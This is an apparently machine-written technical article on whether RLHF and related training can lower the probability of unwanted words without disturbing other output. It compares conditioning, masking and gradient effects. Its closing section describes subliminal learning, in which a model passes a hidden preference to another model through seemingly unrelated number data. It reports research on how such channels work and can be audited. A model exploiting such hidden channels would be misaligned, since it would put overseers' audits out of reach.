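# Can RLHF lower the probability of specific unwanted words without changing the rest of a language model's output?

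## What it would mean for an update to be local

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training by rewarding the kinds of response that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. Developers use RLHF, along with several related methods, to make chatbots more helpful and to make some outputs rarer, such as insults, slurs and advice on committing crimes.

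A local update would lower the probability of toxic words and leave the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. This seems plausible because toxic words are a small part of what a model produces. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes an ideal case in which a dialogue system must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave normally. Every text containing a curse gets probability zero, and the probability of every other text is scaled by the same factor. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) calls this goal a "minimal targeted update". Neither paper claims that ordinary training achieves it.

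The premise that toxic text is rare seems fair on average. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* reports that a classifier gave samples from a conventionally trained model with 124 million parameters a mean toxicity score of 0.0141. That score is not the share of samples that were toxic, and the model is tiny by current standards. Toxicity also varies a lot by prompt. The paper describes ten rounds of automated search for prompts that provoke bad output, and the prompts grew more effective with each round. So a word can be very rare overall and still be a likely continuation in a quarrel.

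### Tokens, prefixes and where the probability goes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes a prefix (the prompt plus any text generated so far) and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives a probability for every token. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution.

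Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the prefix, and repeats the computation.

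The probability of a complete text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, which RLHF Book's *Definitions* writes as

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

If "all" has probability .44 and "the" has probability .77 after it, the pair "all the" has probability .44 × .77, or about .34. The model computes the probability of every sentence this way, from its next-token distributions, and has no separate list of sentence probabilities that a developer could edit. Each sampled token becomes part of the prefix for all later tokens, so a change to one word could spread through the text, which is called a cascade.

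The probabilities after any prefix add up to 1, so lowering one token's probability must raise at least one other. If a developer removes "that" from the four-word example, its .08 must be redistributed among the other three words. One way is to divide their probabilities by .92, which gives about .48, .36 and .16. All three rise, but their relative odds stay the same, so "all" is still about 1.35 times as likely as "the". Lowering the logit of "that" while holding the other logits fixed has this effect, because the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits.

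Another option is to give the whole .08 to "your", which then rises from .15 to .23. This removes "that" just as completely, but "your" goes from less than half as likely as "the" to about 70% as likely. Zhang and colleagues point out that standard training losses for unwanted tokens do not distinguish between these outcomes. Such losses lower the bad token's probability without specifying which tokens receive it. Since that probability must go somewhere, no update can literally satisfy "nothing else changes", but we can test whether the other tokens keep their relative odds.

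### Three senses of "local"

Even that version is ambiguous, because there is more than one thing whose odds could stay put.

An update has *locality within a prediction* if, after a given prefix, only the unwanted token loses probability and the others keep their relative odds, as when "that" disappeared and the probabilities of the other three words rose by the same factor.

*Locality across contexts* means that predictions stay the same after any prefix unrelated to the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model that has learned to avoid insults should complete a recipe as it did before the update.

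*Locality over whole outputs* means that the update preserves the relative probabilities of complete harmless responses. For example, if one harmless response was twice as likely as another before the update, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

An update can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that a developer wants fewer insults, that "bastard" is a single token, and that the developer's fix deletes this token after every prefix and rescales the probabilities of the other tokens. This fix is local within each prediction but not across contexts, because it also changes how the model continues a history essay that calls William the Conqueror "William the Bastard", where the word isn't used as an insult. A more selective fix might leave history essays unchanged but, in a quarrel, give all of the insult's probability to "gentleman", which would make it local across contexts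 but not within the prediction.

Two ways of removing insults from whole outputs leave different mixtures of harmless text, which is harder to see from a single prediction. Some openings lead to insults more often than others. Blocking each insult at the moment it would appear leaves those openings as common as before, whereas discarding every complete response that contains an insult makes them rarer.

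Words that span several tokens blur things further. The first piece of a slur may also be the first piece of an innocent word, and Zhang and colleagues note that an annotator should then leave that piece unmarked. (For simplicity, their own annotations assume that an undesirable phrase is undesirable from its first token.)

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Researchers need to measure the distance between the updated model and the reference model, which is the model before the update. Two measures are common in this literature.

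Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of log-ratios:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

If training lowers an unwanted token's probability from 1% to 0.1%, and all other tokens are treated as a single alternative, the total variation distance is 0.009, the amount of probability that moved. KL divergence depends on the order of the models. With the new model as P, the reference model as Q and natural logarithms, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.0067 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0141. If training removes the token altogether, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.010 and KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because the reference model still gives the token some probability and the new model gives it none.

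These values also hold for the full vocabulary, provided that the other tokens keep their relative odds. Suppose the freed 0.9% all goes to one rare token, which rises from 0.1% to 1%. Total variation distance is still 0.009, but KL roughly triples, to about 0.021. Unlike total variation distance, which depends only on how much probability moves, KL also depends on where it goes. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes a 2026 method, DPPO, that uses a two-outcome form of total variation to decide which tokens to leave out of a training update.

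### How developers change the probabilities

Most chatbots start as a network trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It keeps the same training objective but uses text made up of instructions and good responses, which the model learns to imitate.

RLHF takes three steps. People compare pairs of responses and mark which of the two they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict the preferred response, and so gives any response a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

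average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given amount of drift. They show that the penalty is doing essential work. Without it, the best solution puts all probability on the single highest-scoring text (or on several, if they tie), and this would be so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With it, the best solution is a reweighted version of the reference model.

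Two features of this procedure affect whether an update is local. First, the reward applies to a complete response, so it doesn't identify which word caused a low score. The lower reward for a rude but informative answer applies to the information as well as the rudeness. Second, practitioners estimate the penalty by averaging over the new model's own samples on the training prompts, so a large shift after a prefix that those samples seldom reach adds almost nothing to it.

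The penalty is also less common than older descriptions of RLHF suggest. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it. Most of these are for agents that use tools, where the reward often comes from an automatic check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR) instead of a model of human preferences. He argues that reinforcement learning still tends to stay fairly close to its starting point because, unlike SFT, it trains on text the model already produces.

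Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of data as RLHF, pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but needs no separate reward model or sampling during training. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, comparing each probability with the one the reference model assigns. DPO is derived from the formula for the model that maximizes reward under the KL penalty.

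### Small changes to the weights

How much training changes a network's weights, the numbers from which it computes its logits, is separate from all three senses of locality. People sometimes overlook this when they argue that a small change in the weights can only have changed the network's behaviour slightly.

Temperature is a single number that affects the prediction after every prefix, because the software divides every logit by it before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59 and lowers the probability of "that" from .08 to .02. Temperature is not itself a weight, but changing a weight that scaled the logits would also affect the prediction after every prefix.

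Changing many weights can also leave the output unchanged. The last layer of a typical model has one row of weights per token. Adding the same numbers to every row shifts all the logits by the same amount after any given prefix. A common shift doesn't affect the softmax probabilities, so they stay the same even though tens of thousands of rows have changed. The effect of a weight change depends on how the network uses the weights, and because all predictions share most of them, an update aimed at one token can change the probabilities of others. Testing whether an update was local therefore requires comparing the model's output distributions before and after it.

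### Why developers care

If suppression were local in all three senses, a developer could fix unwanted words one at a time, like bugs. But each fix may cause new faults, and there are early examples of this. In a 2021 study cited by Zhang and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues trained a model on data filtered for toxicity. The model became worse at predicting text in general, and disproportionately worse for text associated with minority groups. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern that year when they fine-tuned an existing model on detoxified data, and the damage grew the longer they trained. This is plausibly because a filter discards whole passages, including harmless language that tends to occur near toxic language.

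Fluency can also suffer. When Zhang and colleagues tried a standard loss that lowers the probability of flagged tokens and supports the rest, word repetitions became 17 times as frequent on one dataset and 38 times as frequent on another. Some of the probability removed from the flagged tokens had shifted to repeated words.

Refusals are a subtler side effect, because a refusal contains no bad words and scores well on any toxicity measure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) warns that focusing too much on avoiding harm can produce "safe" responses that do not address what the person needed. Toxicity measures can also miss a loss of diversity. If a model gives one inoffensive answer where it used to give twenty, the update was not local over whole outputs, even though the model produces no objectionable sentences.

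An update can also cause losses that have no visible link to the target. Lambert recalls that the developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, found that its performance had dropped on public language benchmarks, and mixed ordinary next-token training back into the objective to repair it. They could repair the drop because existing benchmarks had revealed it. A regression in a skill or writing style that no test covered would have remained in the released model.

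## The smallest change that removes an unwanted word

Suppose, as an idealisation, that the reward penalises only one unwanted word and that training finds the best possible solution. Complete responses without the word then keep exactly the same odds relative to each other. The relative odds of individual words within those responses generally change, because harmless words that tend to come before the unwanted one also become rarer.

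### The best solution under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, KL-penalised RLHF looks for the distribution p over responses y that maximises

Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / p₀(y) ).

Here r(y) is the reward, p₀ is the reference model and β is the weight on the KL penalty. We can fold the reward into the logarithm, because r(y) equals β · ln(exp(r(y)/β)). The whole expression becomes

−β · Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / [p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

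The values in square brackets are positive but need not add up to 1. If Z is their sum, dividing by Z turns them into a probability distribution:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to maximise is then β · ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*). Only the second term depends on p. KL divergence is zero if two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at p = p*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and p* is the posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r(y)) equals that probability, and p* is the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

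For any two responses, Z cancels:

p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

Two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds. If the reward is 0 for every response without the unwanted word and −c for every response with it, all the clean responses keep their odds relative to each other, which is locality over whole outputs. Suppose the reference model produces the word in 1% of responses and c is about 2.3β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. This cuts the odds of those responses tenfold. Their share falls to about 0.1%, and every clean response becomes about 0.9% more likely.

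This depends on the reward being the same for every clean response, but a learned reward model gives clean responses different scores. If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores one polite answer 0.5 higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e⁵, or about 148. Perfect optimisation would therefore change a great deal of harmless text.

As the penalty c grows without limit, the probability of responses containing the word goes to zero, and p* approaches the reference model conditioned on the word's absence. If those responses had total probability ε under the reference model, the probability of every other response is divided by 1 − ε in the limit. The total variation distance from the reference model is then ε, and the KL divergence is −ln(1 − ε).

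No model that avoids the word entirely can be closer to the reference model than the conditioned distribution is, on either measure. For total variation distance, this is because any such model must move at least ε of probability. For KL, the divergence of any distribution q over clean responses from the reference model is −ln(1 − ε) plus q's divergence from the conditioned distribution. Conditioning is therefore the unique minimum for KL. It is one of many for total variation distance, since a model that gave all the freed probability to a single clean response would also move just ε.

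These formulas support the idea that a rare word can be removed without changing much else. Conditioning on the word's absence changes the probability of any set of responses by at most ε. If one response in a thousand contained the word, the share of responses that mention France, or that end with a question, changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. But ε depends on the prompt, and when a quarrel in the prompt makes the word likely, even the ideal update must be large.

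A developer can get this distribution without training by using rejection sampling, in which the software generates a response, discards it if it contains the word, and tries again. This takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average, or about 1.01 if 1% of responses contain the word. However, some prompts need many attempts, and the software must check a complete response before the user sees any of it. Training methods, including Zhang and colleagues' Targeted Negative Training, try to suppress the word by changing the model's weights.

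Training may not fully reach the target distribution p*, because there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces it. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat choosing the wrong target distribution as a separate failure from approximating the right one badly.

### What happens to each word

A language model generates one token at a time, so conditioning has to appear as a change in its next-token distributions. Let S(prefix) be the probability that the reference model, continuing from that prefix, finishes without producing the unwanted word. Bayes' rule then gives

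new P(token | prefix) = old P(token | prefix) · S(prefix + token) / S(prefix).

*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) derives this rule for outputs that must fit a grammar and identifies it as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on how it ends.

S(prefix) is the average of S(prefix + token) over all possible next tokens, weighted by their old probabilities. A token therefore gains probability if the text that follows it is more likely than average to avoid the unwanted word, and loses probability if it is less likely to. The unwanted token has S = 0, so its new probability is zero. Harmless tokens that lead to it more often than average also become less likely.

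For example, suppose the unwanted word is a common ending for "what a load of". Conditioning makes "load" rarer after "what a", and may make "what" slightly rarer at the start of the sentence. The change therefore also affects the words that lead up to the unwanted word.

The cascade can also change a text's subject and tone. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat language models as predictors of the world and argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one way to condition them. They note that information about a later time changes what we should believe about an earlier one. If we learn that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very likely already there yesterday. If we learn that a conversation contains no insults, it is less likely to have started with an accusation. They warn that it's hard to foresee what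 a model will infer from a condition, and they are unsure whether their picture fits models trained with RLHF. The next-token rule above holds either way, because it follows from probability theory alone.

By the same rule, conditioning barely changes the model's output in contexts where the unwanted word is unlikely. If the word can never appear after a prefix, S is 1 for that prefix and all its continuations, so the next-token probabilities there don't change. If a recipe has a 99.99% chance of ending without the word, no next token's probability can rise by more than about 0.01% of its original value. A token can still lose most of its probability, but only if it was likely to lead to the unwanted word.

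### A two-word example

Masking removes the unwanted token at each step and rescales the probabilities of the others. To compare it with conditioning, suppose every response is two words long. The first word is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The unwanted word follows A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.02. A and B each have only one other possible next word, which is clean.

The chance of a clean ending is 0.6 after A, 0.98 after B and 0.79 overall. Conditioning on a clean ending therefore lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.5 · 0.6 / 0.79, or 0.38. Masking leaves the probability of A at 0.5, since neither A nor B is unwanted, and then makes the clean continuation certain.

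| | Reference model | Conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the clean word | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| A, then the unwanted word | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then the clean word | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| B, then the unwanted word | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| First word is A | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Total variation distance from reference | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.236 | 0.266 |

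Conditioning is local over whole outputs because it keeps the odds between the two clean responses at 0.30 to 0.49, but it changes the odds between A and B as first words. Masking is local within each prediction because it keeps the odds between A and B, but it makes the two clean responses equally likely. No update that removes the word can be local in both senses here, since any update that preserved the odds between whole clean responses would be conditioning, and any update that preserved the odds within each prediction would be masking.

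Alpay and Senturk prove that the two give the same next-token distribution exactly when every permitted next token leaves the same chance of finishing without the unwanted word. The conflict disappears if earlier words carry no information about whether the unwanted word is coming, but in ordinary language they usually carry some.

The conflict may be slight, though. Alpay and Senturk also show that the KL divergence between the masked and conditioned predictions is at most ln(S_max / S_min), where S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest chances of a clean ending among the permitted tokens. If these chances all lie between 0.99 and 1, the divergence at that step is at most about 0.01. The divergence is often well below the bound. For the first word of the example, the bound is 0.49 and the divergence is 0.03.

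A softer penalty doesn't avoid the conflict. If training cuts the odds of responses with the unwanted word by only a factor of ten, the ideal update still lowers A from 0.5 to 0.39.

The "smallest change" can mean the smallest at each step or the smallest over the complete response. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) show in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that masking is the smallest change in KL divergence at each step, given the prefix. Over complete responses, conditioning is the smallest, which is why its total in the table is lower.

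The smaller number isn't always the better outcome, either. If A is "what a load of", conditioning seems preferable, because masking leaves the phrase in place and forces an odd ending onto it, such as "what a load of laundry" in the middle of an argument. But if A is the name of a minority group that people often insult online, conditioning would make the model mention the group less, while masking would remove only the insults. A developer has to decide which of these counts as leaving the rest of the output unchanged.

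RLHF is closer to conditioning than to masking, because its reward applies to complete responses. A training loss that lowers the probability of flagged tokens while keeping the relative odds of the other tokens fixed is closer to masking.

### Masking in practice

Developers who need a language model to produce valid code or data files face the same choice between masking and conditioning. They usually use constrained decoding, a form of masking. At each step, the software removes every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that constrained decoding is widely deployed, including in OpenAI's API, and lists avoiding toxic content among the applications of output constraints. Research on constrained decoding has therefore measured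 the gap between masking and conditioning in detail. These measurements probably show the gap at its widest, because format rules often forbid most of what a model would otherwise write, while a ban on one swear word forbids very little.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between conditioning and masking with strings of five binary digits. The rule allows 00000 and any string that begins with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model assigns all strings equal probability, conditioning gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once the model has picked 0, the rule requires the other four digits to be 0, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

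*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in a real code model. The model was asked to complete a line that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a software library. The model gave 57% of its probability to `matrix_rank`, a function that PyTorch no longer has, and 19% to `linalg.matrix_rank`, which is correct. It gave 0.20% to `matrix_power`, a valid function that does something else.

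With masking, `matrix_power` became the most likely answer, at 57.70%. The first token of the obsolete name, "matrix", also begins valid names, so the software did not block it, and the model generated it about 60% of the time. The software then blocked "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability, leaving few sensible options. Conditioning would have carried the effect of the ban back to "matrix", lowering its probability from 60.46% to 0.55% even though that token is allowed.

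*AdapTrack* proposes a remedy of the same name, which backtracks to reconsider earlier tokens when most of the probability after them falls on forbidden continuations. This brings the output close to what conditioning would give. Li and colleagues tested it on 419 functions whose names had changed between two versions of another library, TensorFlow. With the newer version, the model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B gave the right name as its first answer in 7% of cases without any constraint, 18% with masking and 55% with backtracking.

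They designed that test to provoke the problem. On 1,000 real files that use the same functions, the figures were 22%, 36% and 49%. On HumanEval, a general programming benchmark, the model solved 65% of problems without constraints, 64% with masking and 69% with backtracking. The distortion does the most damage when the model strongly favours the forbidden continuation, and does much less in ordinary use.

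Masking can also make a correct answer more likely. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) compares masking with leaving the model unconstrained, for a correct answer that fits the required format. At each step, masking divides the probability of the answer's next token by the total probability of the permitted tokens. This total is at most 1, so masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer.

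The result is compatible with the distortion because masking raises the probabilities of different valid answers by different factors. In the two-word example, masking multiplies the probability of the clean response that starts with A by 1.67 and the probability of the one that starts with B by only 1.02, while conditioning multiplies both by 1.27. Masking is therefore better than conditioning if the response that starts with A is correct, but it amplifies the mistake if that response is wrong.

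Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the answer in a rigid data format. Without masking, the model would have begun with a phrase in plain English, so the first permitted tokens had very low probability. With masking, it gave a correctly formatted answer of 27, but the right answer is 14.

In the next experiment, the model wrote a free-form draft before giving the formatted answer. For a one-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 15% to 39% on school mathematics problems. This is weaker evidence about masking than it looks, because the draft also gives the model room to work out the problem.

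Approximating conditioning more directly requires estimating S, the chance of a clean ending. Calculating S exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible. Özgü and colleagues instead generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and train a small statistical model to predict, from the current position in the grammar and the next token, whether the finished output will be valid. Adding this estimate to masking reduced the KL divergence from the conditioned distribution by a factor of about four to five, and generation took at most 25% longer than with masking alone.

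Dang and colleagues build a simplified copy of the language model for which they can calculate the chance of a valid ending. This makes generation three to ten times slower. On a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, the method raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight candidates generated in parallel, but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with a single candidate. Both groups try to match the distribution that rejection sampling would give. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) does the same for diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right.

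These corrections work well partly because a grammar has explicit rules. Whether a sentence is heading towards an insult depends on its meaning, which no parser tracks, so the same estimate is probably harder to learn for toxic language.

### How small changes add up over a long response

Changes also spread forwards through a text, but there is a limit to how far they can go. Suppose that, after every prefix, the updated model's next-token distribution lies within a total variation distance δ of the reference model's. The distributions over whole responses of T tokens then differ by at most

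1 − (1 − δ)^T.

We can prove this by generating one text from each model at the same time, with the random draws arranged so that the two texts match as often as possible. If two distributions are a distance δ apart, the draws can agree with probability 1 − δ. As long as the texts match, both models continue from the same prefix, so the next tokens also agree with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that all T tokens match is therefore at least (1 − δ)^T. The distance between the two distributions over whole texts can't exceed the chance that the texts differ, so it is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T.

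With δ = 0.001, the bound is 9.5% for a response of 100 tokens and 63% for one of 1,000 tokens. Changing each prediction by a tenth of a percentage point can therefore move most of the probability in the distribution over long responses. Reddy and colleagues show that KL divergence also adds up over the response. Masking contributes ln(1/a) at each step, where a is the total probability of the permitted tokens. If masking removes 0.1% of the probability at every step, the total KL divergence after 1,000 tokens is about 1.

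The bound is sometimes exact. Suppose an unwanted word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after every prefix. About 63% of 1,000-token responses contain it, so any method that removes it completely must move at least 63% of the probability. Masking and conditioning both move exactly that much, because no earlier word makes the unwanted one more or less likely. Few insults are nearly this common. For a word with a probability of 1 in 100,000 at every step, the figure is about 1%.

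The true distance is usually smaller than the bound, because the bound assumes the largest permitted change after every prefix. In the two-word example, conditioning changes predictions most after A, by 0.4. With δ = 0.4 and T = 2, the bound is 0.64, but the true distance is 0.21, partly because half of the responses begin with B, after which very little changes. An RLHF update may also change predictions strongly after a few prefixes and hardly at all after the rest. Measurements on trained models are needed to determine how far the changes extend in practice.

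Once two responses differ in one token, they can go on to differ in many more, even if both models would make almost the same predictions after either text. A large distance between whole responses therefore doesn't mean that the model's behaviour has changed in any particular situation. When δ is small, the new text is usually something the reference model could easily have written after the same first few words.

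Changing the text also doesn't necessarily make it worse. If a model that began every reply with "Hi" now begins every reply with "Hello", the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, but users have lost nothing. An update that adds dangerous medical advice to one reply in a thousand, however, may move only 0.1% of the probability. Total variation distance and KL divergence measure how much the distribution has moved, so someone still has to read the responses to find out whether they got worse.

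## Why a training step on one word moves others

The ideal update describes where perfect training would end. Actual training changes the weights in many small steps, and each step follows the gradient, the direction that improves the training objective fastest. That direction rarely points straight at the ideal update. Even a step that targets one word after one prefix can change the relative odds of the other words there, shift the probabilities of words with similar internal vectors, and alter predictions after other prefixes.

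### Within one prediction

Suppose that a word w has probability p_w after some prefix, and that training takes a step to lower log p_w. The derivative of log p_w is 1 − p_w with respect to w's own logit and −p_j with respect to the logit of any other token j. If the step acts on the logits directly and has size η, it changes

- w's logit by −η(1 − p_w), and
- the logit of every other token j by +η · p_j.

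The other logits rise because raising them increases the sum that softmax divides by, which also lowers w's probability. Raising the most likely token's logit increases that sum fastest. The table shows a vocabulary of four tokens with η = 1, a large step that makes the changes easy to see.

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After the step | Ideal update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted word | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
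| Likeliest token | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.696 | 0.624 |
| Runner-up | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.258 | 0.312 |
| Rare token | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.033 | 0.052 |

To lower the unwanted word's probability by the same amount, the ideal update would multiply every other probability by 1.04. The gradient step instead adds almost 0.10 to the probability of the most likely token. Only 0.04 of that comes from the unwanted word, and the other 0.06 comes from two untargeted tokens. The most likely token goes from 2 times as probable as the runner-up to 2.7 times.

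*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect, a name from Ren's earlier work with Danica Sutherland. Whatever the step size, the unwanted word loses probability because its logit is the only one to drop, and the likeliest other token gains because its logit rises the most. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the starting distribution. For a small step, another token j gains only if p_j + p_w exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. The sum of squares is 0.455 here, and p_j + p_w for the runner-up is lower, so the runner-up loses probability. If all tokens start out equally likely, every token except the unwanted word gains by the same factor, and the step matches the ideal update.

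Squeezing is worst when one token dominates and the unwanted word is already rare. Suppose the unwanted word has probability 0.001 and the others have 0.90, 0.05 and 0.049. The same step lowers the unwanted word's probability by less than 0.001 but raises the most likely token's by 0.055, about 65 times as much. Toxic words are usually rare, so a method that repeatedly lowers the probability of a fixed list of toxic examples will often meet these conditions.

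Sampling from the current model reduces the problem, because a rare word seldom appears in a sample and so seldom triggers a step. If the unwanted word gets a reward of −1 and every other token gets 0, the average step has the same pattern of logit changes, multiplied by p_w. In the table's example, the step would be a twentieth of the size but would still raise the most likely token's logit the most.

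A KL penalty has no effect on the first step, because its gradient is zero until the trained model differs from the reference model. If the logits could move freely and training ran until reward and penalty balanced, the model would end at the ideal update, with the relative odds of the other tokens restored. But the penalty's gradient on each logit is proportional to that token's probability, so tokens that have lost probability recover slowly, and training may stop before they do.

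Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing persists when a model is trained by reinforcement learning on its own samples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on up to 10,000 questions using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which generates several answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. Every 100 steps, they measured how many competition problems the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. This number did not rise steadily with training, which fits the idea that probability was collecting on a few dominant solutions. The evidence is indirect, because anything else that reduced diversity would have the same effect.

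### Pairs of responses

DPO raises one response while lowering another. This removes the squeezing in the simplest case, where both responses are single tokens after the same prefix and the two pushes are equally strong. The +η · p_j terms then cancel, so only two logits move and all the other tokens keep their relative odds. Ren points out that this works only up to the point where the two responses diverge. After that, their prefixes differ, so a push on one no longer offsets a push on the other.

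Ren trained a toy model with 16 tokens on random sequences to see how these effects accumulate. Training on preferred sequences alone made its predictions flatter, because each preferred token raises a different part of the distribution. Training on equal numbers of preferred and rejected tokens made them more peaked, because pushing down most of the rejected tokens shifts probability to whichever token is already most likely.

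The same pattern appeared in real models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren tracked many kinds of response to 500 training prompts during DPO. After prolonged training, nearly every kind had lost probability, including the preferred responses and strings of random words absent from the training data. The probability had moved to a sequence made up of the model's top choice at each position. Ren suggests this is one reason models can fall into repetitive loops after DPO.

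DPO multiplies each training step by a factor that shrinks as the model separates the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly than the reference model does. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, argues that this factor often doesn't shrink the steps enough for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones.

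Since squeezing is worst for unlikely responses, Ren tried making the rejected responses more likely before DPO by including them in supervised fine-tuning. After two rounds of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the baseline's in 65% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 52% of those judged by Claude. After four rounds, they won 69% and 60%. For toxicity, this method would mean first teaching the model to write toxic text, a risk Ren acknowledges.

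### Tokens with similar vectors

A network can't set each token's logit separately, because it computes all the logits after a prefix from the same list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The discussion so far has ignored this constraint. A token's logit is the inner product W_j · h, where W_j is the token's row in the last layer, the unembedding matrix. Pythia-410M, a small open model, has about 50,000 tokens but only 1,024 numbers in its hidden vector, which means many of its rows can't be orthogonal to one another.

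A step that lowers log p_w by moving the hidden vector changes it by −η(W_w − W̄), where W̄ is the average of all the rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The logit of token j then changes by

−η · W_j · (W_w − W̄).

Suppose the unwanted word's row is (1, 0), a second token's is (0.8, 0.6) and a third's is (0, 1). Ignoring W̄, a step of size 1 changes their logits by −1, −0.8 and 0. The second token's logit falls almost as far as the unwanted word's because their rows point in similar directions. A step against one insult may therefore suppress its synonyms, which a developer would probably welcome, but it may also suppress harmless words with similar rows.

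*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) measures this coupling in Pythia-410M and Qwen3.5-0.8B. For each model, Madl fine-tuned a "teacher" copy to give a high probability to one token, such as "seven". A "student" copy then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text. The loss left out the chosen token, so the student was not directly trained to produce it. The student's probability for that token on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 in Pythia and 0.62 in Qwen.

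The tokens that rose along with "seven" were mainly other number words, such as "eight" and "nine", whose rows are similar to the row for "seven". Learning to match the teacher on these words moved the student's hidden vectors in a direction that also raised "seven". Across all other tokens in Pythia, the similarity between a token's row and the chosen token's row correlated at 0.44 with the rise in that token's logit.

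Madl then tested whether this overlap caused the effect. When Madl edited the chosen token's row in Pythia so that it no longer overlapped with its closest neighbours, the token's probability fell below 0.001. The same edit with random directions did nothing. When Madl also left the 100 closest neighbours out of the loss, the probability fell from 0.49 to 0.03, but leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency made no difference. The row edit also removed the effect in a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia.

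These experiments raised a token's probability instead of lowering it. Suppression follows the same algebra with the signs reversed, but its effects may be harder to see. A neighbour with probability 0.00007 can rise ten-thousandfold but can fall by at most 0.00007, so the coupling matters for suppression mainly after prefixes where the neighbour was a likely choice.

### The dispute over unrelated data

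Researchers disagree about whether the same coupling links unrelated words. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning". For example, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls. One proposed explanation, token entanglement, is that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of particular numbers, and vice versa, because their rows overlap.

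Madl found some support for this in a related setup with a favourite digit. When student models trained on number sequences with the digit left out of the loss, the digit's probability rose to 0.017, about 110 times its starting value, and fell to zero after the row edit. But the effect was small, and Madl does not claim that row overlap is the main way preferences pass through such data.

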